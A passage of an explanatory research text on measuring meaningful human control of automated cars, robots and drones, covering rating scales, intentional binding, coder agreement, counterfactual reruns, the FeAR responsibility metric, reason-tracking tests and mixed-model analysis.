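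Researchers in the triage, firefighting and driving experiments all measured meaningful human control itself with statements they had written or adapted from one another. George and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the field lacked methods for directly evaluating whether the interaction between driver and automation supports such control, and they do not present their own seven statements as a comprehensive measure. Validating a scale would take a larger sample and some deliberately extreme conditions. At a minimum, people who can overrule a machine should score higher on authority than people who can only watch it.

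All seven driving statements were also worded positively, so participants who tend to agree with statements will have given high ratings throughout. This has little effect on the links between ratings and behaviour, because the statistical model gives each participant their own baseline. It matters more for claims about the level of a rating, such as the finding that drivers felt fairly responsible in both modes.

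### When to ask

Asking operators questions during the task captures their answers while the feeling is fresh, but it interrupts them. Pausing the simulation two seconds before the car turns towards the motorcyclist would warn the driver that something was about to happen. Asking for a spoken rating without pausing would take attention that the driver needs for the road.

Asking *after each trial* does not interrupt the task, and each rating can be matched with a recording. But the driver already knows how the drive ended, and a narrow escape may raise or lower the rating for everything before it. Asking this often also limits the number of questions. With six statements for each of the seven perceptions, drivers in the simulator would have had to answer 42 after every drive. At five seconds each, these would have taken three and a half minutes, about twice as long as the drive itself.

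It helps to ask only after some of the trials. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, randomly chose roughly one trial in six and asked people after it how responsible they felt for an event on a screen. This works with 144 short trials but not with eight drives.

Questions asked after the session suit matters that people can judge only by comparison, such as which control mode they preferred, but they also depend most on memory. Asking for both a positive and a negative example, as George and colleagues did, keeps the answers from being one-sided but may lead people to search for a problem that barely bothered them. Participants had also rated the same seven ideas eight times by the end of the session, so their answers can't show whether they would have thought about the drive in terms of control or responsibility unprompted.

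A *replay* lets the researcher ask about a particular moment without interrupting it. The triage researchers did something similar when they showed participants four of their team's decisions again. The main danger is hindsight, because an operator who sees the white cane in the replay may sincerely believe that they saw it the first time. The researcher can limit this by first asking what the operator remembers, then playing the recording and stopping it before the outcome.

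### Judging time instead of control

All of these methods rely on self-reports, which may be biased, so psychologists who study the sense of agency have also looked for an indirect measure. In the master's thesis *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, Tiebosch (2024) argues that this research is relevant to the tracking condition. In some of the experiments the thesis reviews, people kept their sense of agency even when a machine took over part of the action, as long as it did what they intended.

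The best-known indirect measure is *intentional binding*, in which people judge the time between an action and its effect to be shorter when they feel they caused the effect. In the simplest version, a person presses a key, hears a tone half a second later and estimates the gap. In another version, the person watches a rotating clock hand and reports where it was at the keypress or at the tone. The keypress tends to seem later, and the tone earlier, than when each occurs alone. Participants don't need to know that the researcher is interested in control, so they have less reason to give the answer they think the researcher expects.

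Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, tried this with an autopilot. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, with no particular expertise in flying, supervised a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft appeared on its path, somebody or something had to choose a new heading, enter it and engage it. The system always detected the conflict, but the rest of the work depended on the level of automation:

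| Level of automation | Choosing the heading | Entering it | Engaging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic decision | System | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic decision and entry | System | System | Participant |
| Full automation | System | System | System |

A message then showed whether the conflict was resolved. It appeared 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds after the command took effect, and participants estimated this delay on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. After nine trials at each level, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

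The more the system did, the longer the delay seemed (F(3,36) = 26.15, p < 0.01) and the less people felt they had caused the manoeuvre (F(3,36) = 46.20, p < 0.01). Both measures changed from each level to the next. Berberian and colleagues also correlated the two measures for each person across the four levels. The average correlation was −0.84, meaning that shorter delay estimates went with a stronger feeling of having caused the manoeuvre.

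That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because each person contributed only four pairs of numbers, and two measures that both change steadily with automation will correlate strongly even if they change for different reasons. Participants gave one rating for nine trials, so the researchers could not check whether the delay seemed shorter on the trials in which a person felt more in control.

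The direct rating deserves more attention than it usually gets. Even with only 13 participants, ratings of how much they had caused the manoeuvre differed between all four levels of automation. In the triage experiment, ratings of subjective control did not reliably differ between full authority and none. The tasks were very different, but this is some evidence that the triage scale failed because of its wording. However, the 13 participants may simply have reported how many steps they had carried out.

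### Does binding measure agency at all?

In Berberian and colleagues' fully automatic condition, participants did not press anything. They judged the delay that began with a green light and a sound marking the system's own command. Comparisons with this condition therefore mix the feeling of control with the effect of moving a finger, which can by itself change how long an interval seems.

Gutzeit and colleagues tested this objection in two experiments with 40 people each. In the first, participants either pressed a key that turned a symbol yellow or watched a symbol appear and change colour. They then held down the space bar for as long as they thought the interval before the colour change had lasted. They underestimated it by 149 milliseconds after their own keypress and by 79 milliseconds when watching. This difference is the usual binding effect.

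In the second experiment, participants pressed a key in both conditions. In one condition, the symbol had already been changing colour at random, so its last change seemed unrelated to the keypress. Participants felt responsible for the colour change only in the other condition, but they underestimated the interval by about the same amount in both, by 131 milliseconds when they felt responsible and 143 when they did not (p = 0.496). The researchers later added a Bayesian analysis, in which the data were about seven times more likely if there was no binding effect than if there was one of the expected size. However, the two conditions did differ at the shortest interval, 300 milliseconds.

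This cannot fully explain the results of the autopilot experiment, because participants pressed a key at three of the four levels and their estimates still differed. But those levels also differed in how much work came before the keypress. Gutzeit and colleagues describe a theory in which a demanding task draws attention away from time, making intervals seem shorter. Choosing and entering a heading is more demanding than pressing one button, so the theory could account for Berberian and colleagues' results without reference to agency.

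In *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024) compared voluntary movements, passive movements and external events that were about equally predictable. Intervals seemed no shorter after voluntary movements than after passive ones, but shorter after both than after external events. They attribute binding to prediction and the combining of sensory signals, and question whether it is a reliable indirect measure of the sense of agency. Woolford and Suzuki (2026) also conclude that binding mainly reflects how predictable the link between movement and sensation is.

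Other researchers still defend the measure. *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), a meta-analysis of 75 published studies, describes binding as reliable and reports stronger effects for more voluntary actions. It also finds that the shift in the outcome's perceived time depends on other factors, such as the sense involved, whether the outcome is pleasant, and how long it takes to arrive. The meta-analysis covers the clock method, so it does not directly support the interval estimates that Berberian and colleagues used.

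The delay is a problem because its role differs between studies. Berberian and colleagues found no effect of automation at 750 milliseconds, their shortest delay, but a strong one at the two longer delays. In a virtual-reality experiment by Mariano et al. (2026), binding appeared only at the shortest delay, 200 milliseconds, and only when an avatar's hands copied the participant's movements. Binding and direct ratings are also not interchangeable, because participants in that experiment reported more agency for active than for passive movements whether or not the avatar responded.

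Binding is also awkward for continuous control such as steering, where there is no single action followed by a delayed effect. Hoesl, Lehmann and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Evaluation Framework*, had eight people steer a film camera with an on-screen joystick or with hand gestures. To give participants an interval to estimate, they ended each take with a stop signal and confirmed the stop 500 to 1,500 milliseconds later. Estimates were shorter with the joystick (p = 0.019), and participants reported more control with it on six rating items (p = 0.047). But the interval came after the steering ended, so it is hard to tell how much the estimates reflect the steering. Hoesl and colleagues recommend using both direct and indirect measures, partly because it is hard to be sure what an indirect one measures.

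A remote operator's stop button would fit the method better, because pressing it is a single action that a message can confirm. The robot would have to stop immediately, with only the confirmation delayed, because delayed braking would reduce the control the experiment is meant to measure. Given the dispute, interval estimates can at most supplement a direct question about control.

### What two coders made of the open answers

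Open answers avoid many of the problems with ratings, since participants choose their own words. The researchers then have to decide what those words mean, and two people may decide differently. In the driving study, one coder drew up a list of possible factors from the participants' answers, and after some grouping both coders judged independently whether each factor was present. For the 57 candidate factors, their judgements were:

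| | Coder 2: present | Coder 2: absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder 1: present** | 38 | 9 |
| **Coder 1: absent** | 10 | 0 |

They agreed on 38 of 57 factors, or 67%. Some of that agreement could be luck, so researchers usually correct for chance:

$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.667, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. *Cohen's kappa* and *Gwet's AC1* both use this formula but calculate p_e differently.

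Kappa compares the observed agreement, 0.667, with the agreement expected if each coder had assigned the same number of "present" labels at random. Coder 1 chose "present" for 47 of the 57 factors and coder 2 for 48. At random, they would both choose "present" in 47/57 × 48/57 = 69.4% of cases and both choose "absent" in 10/57 × 9/57 = 2.8%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.722, and kappa is (0.667 − 0.722)/(1 − 0.722) = −0.20, which means the coders agreed less often than expected by chance.

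AC1 uses the average share of "present" labels, which is 95 out of 114, or 0.833. Chance agreement is then 2 × 0.833 × 0.167 = 0.278, so AC1 is (0.667 − 0.278)/(1 − 0.278) = 0.54. The two coefficients differ because, as one label comes to dominate, the estimate of chance agreement rises for kappa but falls for AC1, which is based on the assumption that the coders were mostly not guessing.

George and colleagues consider AC1 more robust than kappa here and attribute the negative kappa to the empty cell, since the coders never agreed that a factor was absent. But that cell may be empty because a factor was listed only if somebody had seen it in the answers, which made it unlikely that both coders would reject it. Neither coefficient can show whether the coders would have recognised an absent factor.

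The researchers' description of the method adds to the uncertainty because it doesn't match the published counts. They write that they counted each pairing of a factor with a response as one item, but 57 factors and 24 participants would give well over a thousand pairings, and most factors would be absent from most answers. The published counts fit a single judgement per factor. The coders then discussed their 19 disagreements and merged overlapping factors to reach the final 47. To count how often each factor matters, the researchers would have to fix the list first and then apply it separately to each participant's answers, preferably using new participants.

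### Three questions for the robot operator

In the delivery-robot example, the simulation could pause once the robot has passed the pedestrian, or has waited long enough for the situation to resolve. The operator would then answer three questions about that robot, in this order:

| Question | Property | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| What was robot 4 about to do when it came up to the pedestrian, and why? | Shared representations | Compare the answer with the robot's log |
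| I had enough time to change what robot 4 did. | Ability to control | Rating from 1 to 10, or "I didn't notice the situation" |
| Suppose the pedestrian had been hurt. Divide 100 points of blame between yourself, the company that runs the robots and the people who designed them. | Link to a responsible human | Points the operator assigns to themselves |

The question does not mention a cane or a cyclist, so it does not reveal what the operator may have missed. It also works for runs in which the robot was right or there was no conflict. If the researcher asked it only after mistakes, the operator would know from being asked that there had been one.

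The open question comes first because operators who saw the ratings first would know what to look for. The researcher can check the answer. For example, an operator understood the robot if they say it was going to pass at 40 centimetres because it hadn't registered the cane, but not if they say it was in a hurry. The second question is only about time. The researcher already knows from the design what authority the operator had, and an operator who had the time but couldn't find the right button wouldn't know how to answer a question about both time and authority.

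The blame question avoids simply repeating what participants heard at the start, that the operator is responsible for how the robots pass people. If operators give themselves 70 points in the *consent* design, where they approved the pass, and 30 in the *veto* design, where they let it happen, the company learns something about how its design affects the way operators see their part in an accident, but not who would deserve the blame. An operator with six robots to watch and 12 seconds to act may accept 70 points without having had a fair chance to prevent the injury.

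## Which objective metrics can stand for control?

Whether that operator had a fair chance depends on how much time was left, what else needed attention and whether a command would still have changed anything. The simulator's log records much of this, along with every command the operator gave and the robot's path. Researchers can compute dozens of metrics from such a log. Most relate to control, but a metric of how hard an operator worked can't replace one of how much difference the operator made.

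### Opportunity, exercise, effect and outcome

| Class | Examples | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Seconds between the first sign of trouble and the last useful response; number of safe moves left | Whether anyone could have changed the outcome | Whether the operator noticed the chance or took it |
| Exercise | Interventions, steering force, reaction time | What the operator did | Whether it was necessary and whether it mattered |
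| Effect | Difference between the actual outcome and the outcome without the operator's input | Whether the operator's action mattered | Whether the operator understood or intended the difference |
| Quality of outcome | Distance from a collision, compliance with guidelines | How well the human and the machine did together | Which of them produced the result |

Engineers can often measure the opportunity for control before testing a system with operators. If a car sounds its alarm one second before a crash, even an excellent driver has almost no control. An alarm 20 seconds before a crash doesn't show that the driver has control, because the driver may spend all 20 seconds looking at a phone.

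The exercise of control is easy to record, and most of the metrics in George and colleagues' driving experiment measure it: reaction time, maximum torque, steering reversals, takeovers and, in part, torque conflict. Minimum time to collision and jerk describe the quality of the outcome. Trajectory deviation comes closest to measuring effect, because the stored path is roughly where the car would have gone by itself. None of the nine metrics measures opportunity.

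Intervention counts are particularly hard to interpret. Suppose two operators each intervene ten times in an hour, one with a machine that made ten mistakes and the other with a machine that made one. The first operator may have excellent control over a bad machine, while the second may be nervous or may have misunderstood what the machine was doing. The count is informative only when researchers also know how often an intervention was needed, as in the hit rate for the firefighting robot. SafeTeam's *Human-Machine Collaboration in Operations and Performance Monitoring* (2025), a guide from an EU-funded aviation project, points out that system logs record the frequency and timing of overrides but not the context or the reasoning behind them.

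The quality of the outcome usually matters most to other road users, but it is weak evidence of control. A train passenger can arrive safely without any control over the train. Compliance with the guidelines had the same weakness in the triage experiment.

A convincing case that a design gives its operators control would therefore need evidence that they had the opportunity to exercise it and that doing so had an effect. Evidence of how they exercised control helps explain how the opportunity led to the effect.

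### Checking what the operator knew

Time to intervene is of little use to an operator who doesn't know that anything is wrong. Researchers can use a *situation-awareness probe* to check what the operator knows. They pause the simulation without warning, blank the screens, ask factual questions and compare the answers with the state of the simulation at that moment. The best-known such procedure is Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, from the late 1980s.

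In the motorcyclist scenario, a researcher could ask the driver where the nearest motorcycle is, whether the car is responding to it, and where the car will be in three seconds. These questions cover the three levels of situation awareness. The driver still has to answer in words, but the answers are right or wrong, so the score doesn't depend on how confident or modest the driver is.

Guessing inflates the score. With four possible answers per question, as in the firefighting quiz, somebody who knows nothing will get a quarter of them right on average. Researchers can correct for this:

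$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{s - 0.25}{1 - 0.25}$$

Here s is the share of correct answers. Five correct answers out of eight give s = 0.625 and a corrected score of 0.5.

More seriously, probes can change what they measure. SafeTeam lists low intrusiveness among the properties of a good measure, meaning that the measure should not alter the operator's state. A driver who has just answered a question about motorcycles will look out for motorcycles. Researchers can reduce this effect by pausing at random moments, most of them uneventful, and by varying the questions. They can also let some participants work without pauses and check whether those participants behave differently.

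Eye tracking shows whether and when the driver looked at the motorcyclist, without the interruption. But people can look at something without taking it in, so a glance is weaker evidence of awareness than a correct answer. Other bodily signals are even harder to interpret. SafeTeam notes that heightened arousal could mean stress, engagement or surprise, and recommends combining such signals with other measures.

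### Rerunning the event without the human

To measure effect, researchers need to know what would have happened if the operator had done nothing. In a simulator, they can save the state at the start of the event, rerun the event from that state without the operator's input, and compare the two outcomes. This is a *counterfactual test*. Formal theories of responsibility use the same idea, as George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) explain in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*. In those theories, an action is *pivotal* for an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it.

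In this invented example, three drivers push the wheel equally hard for one second:

| Driver | What happened | Rerun without the push | Effect of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passed the motorcycle with 0.8 m to spare | Hit the motorcycle | Prevented a crash |
| B | Passed the motorcycle with 0.8 m to spare | Passed with 0.8 m to spare | None |
| C | Hit an oncoming car | Passed the motorcycle with 0.5 m to spare | Caused a crash |

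Steering force cannot distinguish the three drivers, and the outcome alone cannot distinguish A from B. Only the rerun shows that A made a difference and B did not. It also shows that C had a lot of influence, although more of that influence would be undesirable.

In the motorcyclist experiment, every driver who avoided the crash was pivotal, so a test that records only "crash" or "no crash" would give them all the same result. A graded outcome, such as the distance between the two vehicles, would show which drivers avoided the crash comfortably and which only narrowly.

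The accuracy of the rerun depends on how well it simulates other road users. If a cyclist braked because the driver swerved, the cyclist should not brake in a rerun without the swerve. Replaying the cyclist's recorded movements would still show the braking, so the researcher needs a model of how cyclists react. A simulator already has such a model, but for a crash on a real road somebody has to build one, and the result will depend on it.

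Shared control causes a different problem. Suppose two supervisors press the stop button for the same robot at the same moment. Removing either press changes nothing, so neither is pivotal, even though together they stopped the robot. Some theories therefore grade responsibility by how far an action is from being pivotal. Each press is one change away, because it would have been pivotal without the other.

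The test also misses control that an operator exercises by choosing not to intervene. A driver who watches closely and rightly leaves the car alone has no measurable effect on the drive. To find out whether that driver was in control, researchers have to change the situation instead of the input, for example by adding a hazard and recording whether the driver responds.

Finally, "without the human input" is not always well defined. A hand resting on the wheel exerts some force even when the driver has made no decision. Under the *consent* design for delivery robots, a robot that gets no answer waits on the pavement indefinitely. Researchers therefore have to choose a reference input for the rerun, and their choice can determine the result.

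### How many safe moves are left?

The 2025 paper by George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues confronts this choice directly in its own metric, *feasible action-space reduction* (FeAR). The metric rests on the idea that if one party's move leaves another with fewer safe moves, the first party is to some extent causally responsible for where the other one ends up. For the effect of agent i on agent j, the formula is:

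$$\text{FeAR}_{i,j} = Z\!\left(\frac{V_j^{\text{ref}} - V_j^{\text{act}}}{V_j^{\text{ref}} + \varepsilon}\right)$$

V_j^act is the size of j's set of safe moves, given what i actually did. V_j^ref is the size it would have had if i had made a reference move instead and everyone else had acted the same. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and Z limits values to between −1 and 1.

Suppose a pedestrian would have 20 safe moves if a robot behaved as expected, but the robot cuts in and leaves 5. FeAR is (20 − 5)/20 = 0.75. If the robot left no safe moves, FeAR would be 1, meaning complete causal responsibility. If it made way and left 22, FeAR would be −0.1. George and colleagues call positive values assertive and negative ones courteous.

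An earlier version, *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (2023), worked in a grid world. The 2025 version handles continuous movement, where a move is a constant acceleration over a short period. The computer divides all possible accelerations, which vary in strength and direction, into small cells and counts a cell as safe only if no acceleration in it leads to a collision. In one simulated case, a robot turns across a pedestrian's path and shrinks the pedestrian's set of safe moves by 30%, giving a value of 0.3. The pedestrian slows down, which enlarges the robot's set by 10%, giving a value of −0.1.

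FeAR does not depend on how j responds, which is useful for research on control. A pedestrian who leaps aside has lost the same options as one who freezes. The metric therefore describes opportunity separately from skill and also covers near misses. It works in some situations where time to collision is undefined, such as when two agents accelerate past each other on paths that don't cross. FeAR scores can also be counterintuitive. In a simulated crossing, an agent that sped up got out of the other's way and scored −0.2, while one that slowed down blocked the way and scored 0.1.

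A companion value measures how much room an agent has left. It is the number of safe moves the agent has, given what all the others did, divided by the number it would have had if the others had all made their reference moves. For the pedestrian above, this is 5/20 = 0.25. Unlike entropy-based measures of responsibility, neither value splits an outcome between a human and a machine.

The score depends on the reference move, which is the move people would normally expect in that situation. George and colleagues call it the *move de rigueur*. In most of their examples, it is to continue at the same speed in the same direction. Suppose people expect delivery robots to stop for pedestrians, which would leave the pedestrian 20 safe moves. A robot that leaves 5 then scores (20 − 5)/20 = 0.75. If people instead expect robots to keep going, which would leave only 4, the same move scores (4 − 5)/4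 = −0.25 and counts as courteous, even though the pedestrian is in the same danger.

The metric thus assumes that people agree on a norm and that someone has written it down correctly. George and colleagues regard designing acceptable reference moves as an open problem that requires several disciplines and public participation. Until it is solved, researchers should report the value for more than one plausible reference move, because a company that could pick its own could make its robots look considerate without changing how they drive.

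The metric also scores the same behaviour higher in a narrow street, because removing 5 of 20 safe moves gives 0.25 but removing 5 of 10 gives 0.5. That seems right, but it makes locations hard to compare. When two agents close in on a third from both sides, each may score 0 because the other would have caused the collision anyway. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) extends the metric to groups for such cases. The 2025 version also treats agents as points that can accelerate in any direction, which suits pedestrians better than cars, and it ignores anything that happened before the period it measures.

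George and colleagues tested the metric on simulated agents, not on people, so its relation to felt control is unknown. It counts physically safe moves, whether or not the person knows about them. It would therefore overestimate the control of a driver who has 20 safe moves but knows about only two, which is a reason to combine the metric with probes.

### Changing the reasons to test tracking

All of these metrics concern what people did or could do, but the tracking condition is about how the system behaves. The obvious test is to vary the human reasons, keep the road the same and record whether the system's behaviour changes with them.

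Suppose a car comes up behind a slow lorry in 40 simulated drives. In half, the driver is late, and in the other half, the driver is in no hurry. If the car overtakes in 16 of the 20 hurried drives and 6 of the 20 relaxed ones, the score is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. A score of 0 would mean the hurry made no difference. The researcher should also vary something irrelevant, such as the colour of the lorry, and check that the score for it stays close to 0. If it doesn't, the car may be responding to the wrong things, like the classifier that detected snow instead of wolves.

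It would help to calculate this score both for the automation alone and for the automation and driver together. In the motorcyclist experiment, the automation alone would score 0, because its plan was the same whatever the driver wanted. The car with its driver could still score well, but only because the driver did the tracking manually. A design that scores 0.5 with a driver and 0 without one is responsive only while the driver is paying attention.

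*CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga et al., 2026) applies this logic to vision-language models, AI systems that take in images and text and answer in text. Developers of automated cars are exploring these models for interpreting scenes and recommending manoeuvres. The models also produce reasons for their recommendations, but earlier research found that these may be made up afterwards. *CARE-Drive* therefore compares a model's decisions for the same driving scene with and without human reasons, such as safety or fairness, in its instructions.

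The test case comes from a real drive in which a Tesla came up behind a cyclist on a narrow road with double solid yellow lines. The model has to choose between overtaking and staying behind. The researchers first look for the model and prompting strategy whose answers are stable and best match what experts recommend. They then keep these fixed and vary the circumstances, including the time to collision with oncoming traffic, whether another vehicle is waiting behind, and how long the car has been following the cyclist.

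Suryana and colleagues report that stating the reasons significantly changed the model's decisions and brought them closer to the experts' recommendations. The researchers had chosen the setup partly for its agreement with the experts, so this shift is less impressive than it sounds. The model was also more sensitive to some circumstances than to others, which is more informative because it identifies considerations that a model's decisions may not adequately reflect. The reasons came from the researchers' text and not from a person in the car, so the study tests whether a model responds to stated reasons, but not whether a driver could communicate those reasons on the road.

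Other work scores how well a path fits people's reasons. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (2025) expresses reasons such as obeying the traffic rules as mathematical functions, gives adjustable weights to the people involved, and adds a term that discourages leaving anyone out. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) applies scores for human reasons to a simulated car behind a cyclist. With its ordinary controller, the car stayed behind the cyclist and reached its goal safely in 35 seconds, but the scores fell as the drive went on. With a component that could replan the route, the car overtook the cyclist, briefly breaking a traffic rule, and all the scores returned to 1 once it was back in its lane.

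A high score of this kind shows that the path suits the reasons in the researchers' model. A car that overtakes every cyclist would also score well on that road. To show that the car tracks reasons, the researchers would have to rerun the scene with different ones, such as those of a driver who is happy to wait, and see whether the car stays behind the cyclist.

### What defence and driving researchers have proposed

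According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) published its study of meaningful human control on 14 January 2026. Nordic Defence Sector reports that the study identifies 17 possible methods for ensuring control, from design guidelines to metrics. It remains unsettled which of the metrics work. The STO called for "robust evaluation metrics" in its summary of a 2024 symposium on human control in information warfare.

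In *Team Metrics* (2024), a paper from that symposium, Van Miltenburg and colleagues argue that teams of people who control several drones together need distributed metrics of teaming, coordination and readiness. In the terms used here, readiness is closest to opportunity and coordination to exercise. Measuring them across the team makes sense because when one operator is overloaded, a colleague may have time to step in. However, a team can be ready and well coordinated without affecting what the drones do.

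Calvert describes another proposal from the debate on weapons that could be turned into a metric. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini propose "if–then" rules, in which the "if" part specifies the mission, the place and how the weapon will operate, and the "then" part specifies what a human must do. An auditor could calculate how often people took the required action. If the rules required approval 50 times and the log contains 40 approvals, the rate is 80%. The rate would show that approvals were missing, but not whether the operator considered each approval or gave it by reflex.

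The cascade score of Calvert and his co-authors quantifies tracing in automated driving. The *proximity scale* of Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio addresses tracking by ordering human reasons from distal to proximal. Calvert regards the scale as abstract, and it does not produce a number, but it helps researchers decide whose reasons to vary. They could change the speed limit to test whether the car tracks the regulator's reasons, and change how much of a hurry the driver is in to test whether it tracks the driver's.

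### Rules for choosing a metric

According to SafeTeam's guide, a measure should change when the thing it is meant to measure changes, not change for other reasons, and help identify the cause. A single metric rarely meets all three criteria, so the guide recommends combining metrics. The driving experiment suggests four more specific rules for research on control.

Researchers should state before the experiment how they expect each metric to relate to each rating, including the direction. George and colleagues predicted that drivers who took over more often would feel more responsible but less understood. Without such predictions, researchers could count almost any result for takeovers as a success, because they could explain a relationship in either direction afterwards.

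A metric also needs the same definition in every condition. In both modes of the driving experiment, reaction time began when the automation's torque changed faster than 0.18 newton metres per second, but it ended at a different event in each mode. A common end point could be when the driver's torque first exceeds 0.2 newton metres. George and colleagues have published their data and scripts, so other researchers could check how much of the large difference between the modes would remain with that end point.

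The metric must be independent of the questionnaire. If a score includes the operator's ratings, its correlation with those ratings means little. Timing can also undermine independence, because an operator who has just failed a quiz about the robot may rate their control lower as a result. It is safer to ask for the rating first or to give the quiz in separate runs.

Finally, the metric should describe the event the operator is judging. A three-second struggle at the wheel with an average torque conflict of 2 adds only 6/103, or about 0.06, to the average for a 103-second drive. George and colleagues therefore recommend metrics for particular moments, such as the timing of a manoeuvre or a burst of opposing torque. The ratings then have to refer to the same moments, or a metric for one moment will be compared with a rating of the whole drive.

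### Three metrics for the delivery robot

The company's two designs make these rules harder to follow than they sound. In the *veto* design, the operator has 12 seconds before the robot passes the person with the white cane. In the *consent* design, the robot waits for an answer. The following metrics have one definition for both:

| Metric | Class | How to compute it | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
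| Usable time | Opportunity | Seconds from the moment the conflict is visible until a command can no longer change the pass, up to 30, minus seconds spent on other robots | More usable time goes with higher ratings for "I had enough time" |
| Right decision | Exercise | 1 if the operator changes a wrong plan or leaves a right one alone, otherwise 0 | Operators who describe the robot's plan correctly decide correctly more often |
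| Distance gained | Effect | Smallest distance to any person on the pavement, minus the same distance in the rerun | Operators who changed the distance more assign themselves more of the blame |

The 30-second limit is necessary because a robot waiting for consent would otherwise give the operator unlimited time. Subtracting the seconds spent on other robots shows whether the consent design actually gives the operator that much time on a busy street. If another robot takes up 7 of the 12 seconds in the veto design, 5 remain. If a queue of requests takes up 19 of the 30 seconds in the consent design, 11 remain, which is more than in the veto design but much less than 30.

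Under the second metric, operators earn credit for not intervening when a robot waits for the hidden cyclist, so an operator who stops every robot can't get a perfect score.

For the third, the rerun uses an imaginary operator who never changes a plan, doing nothing in the veto design and approving every request at once in the consent design. Distances above 1.5 metres count as 1.5, because stopping a robot halfway down the street shouldn't count as better control than giving the pedestrian enough room. An operator who widens the pass from 0.4 to 1.5 metres scores 1.1. One who overrules the waiting robot and steers it to within 0.3 metres of the cyclist, when it would have stayed 1.2 metres from everyone, scores −0.9. The second operator also had a large effect on what the robot did, so the prediction about blame uses the size of the change regardless of sign.

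## How should the experiment be run and the two kinds of data be linked?

After a run, two operators may both say they had enough time, even though one widened a robot's pass by a metre and the other did nothing. Researchers can't learn much from one pair of runs like this. They need many runs from each person, arranged so that practice, fatigue or luck alone can't produce a link between ratings and metrics.

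### From the first practice drive to the last question

Drivers need time to get used to a steering wheel that pushes back. *Familiarisation* lets them do most of that learning before the drives used in the analysis. Otherwise researchers could mistake the learning for an effect of whichever condition came later. George and colleagues gave each driver four practice drives: manual on an empty road, manual in traffic, and one in traffic under each control mode. A fixed number of practice drives suits fast learners better than slow ones, so researchers could also let people practise until two drives in a row go about equally well.

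A *manual baseline* shows how a person drives and uses the rating scale without automation. If a driver rates control at 6 when driving manually, a 6 with automation does not indicate a loss of control. In the driving study, the baseline was a single drive that always came before the automated drives, so any comparison with it includes the effect of practice. A second manual drive at the end would show how much drivers had improved.

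*Repeated trials* in each condition let researchers compare a person's drives with one another. With only one drive per mode, they couldn't tell whether a driver reacted late because of the mode or a moment's distraction.

*Counterbalancing* spreads the effects of order evenly over the conditions. If every driver did shared control first, they would be more practised but also more tired when they reached traded control. George and colleagues drew a random order of the eight automated drives for each participant. This balances the order on average, but one mode can still come slightly earlier by chance. Pairing participants and giving both the same order, but with the modes swapped, removes the imbalance. For the positions of the vehicles and motorcycles, they used a *Latin square*, a table in which each arrangement appears once in every row and every column. If the rows are participants and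 the columns are trials, no arrangement always comes first, and no mode gets all the easy arrangements.

Asking questions after each trial links every rating to one recording. The more probing questions come in the closing questionnaire so that they can't influence the ratings.

Finally, researchers can *register* their hypotheses and analysis plan publicly before they collect data. If they could define reaction time in three ways, treat extreme values in two ways, and include or leave out the first drive, they would have 12 possible analyses. If they report only the best-looking one, a p-value below 0.05 is much weaker evidence than it seems. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* treats such choices as a form of multiple testing. George and colleagues set out their predictions in detail but do not mention registering them. However, 14 of the 15 predictions about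 ratings failed, so it is very unlikely that they chose these predictions to fit the results.

### The mixed model, term by term

To relate the ratings to the metrics, George and colleagues fitted one model for each of the seven ratings. In the notation of statistical software, it is:

score ~ metrics + condition + (1|participant)

Written out for participant i on drive j, with nine metrics, this becomes:

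$$\text{score}_{ij} = \beta_0 + u_i + \beta_1 x_{1,ij} + \dots + \beta_9 x_{9,ij} + \gamma\, m_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

β₀ is the rating that an average participant gives under shared control when every metric is at its average. The term (1|participant) in the software's notation corresponds to u_i, which is how far participant i's ratings generally lie above or below that level. Statisticians call it a *random intercept*. Each β is the slope for one metric, the change in the rating that goes with one standard deviation more of that metric. m is 0 for shared and 1 for traded control, so γ is the difference between the modes. Whatever the model can't explain ends up in e.

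In an invented example, β₀ is 6.0 and a driver who tends to give high ratings has a u of 1.2. On a drive under traded control, where γ is −1.0, this driver's torque conflict is one standard deviation above average. The slope for conflict is −0.34, so the model predicts a rating of 6.0 + 1.2 − 1.0 − 0.34 = 5.86. If the driver answers 5, e is −0.86.

In the model, people can start from different levels, but everyone has the same slopes. Some drivers may hate a resisting wheel while others don't mind it. A *random slope* would allow for this by giving each person their own β for conflict. If slopes differ between people and the model leaves this out, eight drives by one unusual person count as eight separate pieces of evidence, and the p-values come out too small.

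*Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* reports simulated experiments with no true interaction between three factors. The false positive rate of a model with only random intercepts rose with the number of trials per person, from 6.9% with 4 repetitions to 12.4% with 8 and 19.7% with 16, when it should have been 5%. With the full set of random slopes, the rate stayed between 4.6% and 6.2%. However, in the simulations of *Accessible analysis of longitudinal data with linear mixed effects models*, a model with an unnecessary random slope was slightly less likely to detect a real effect.

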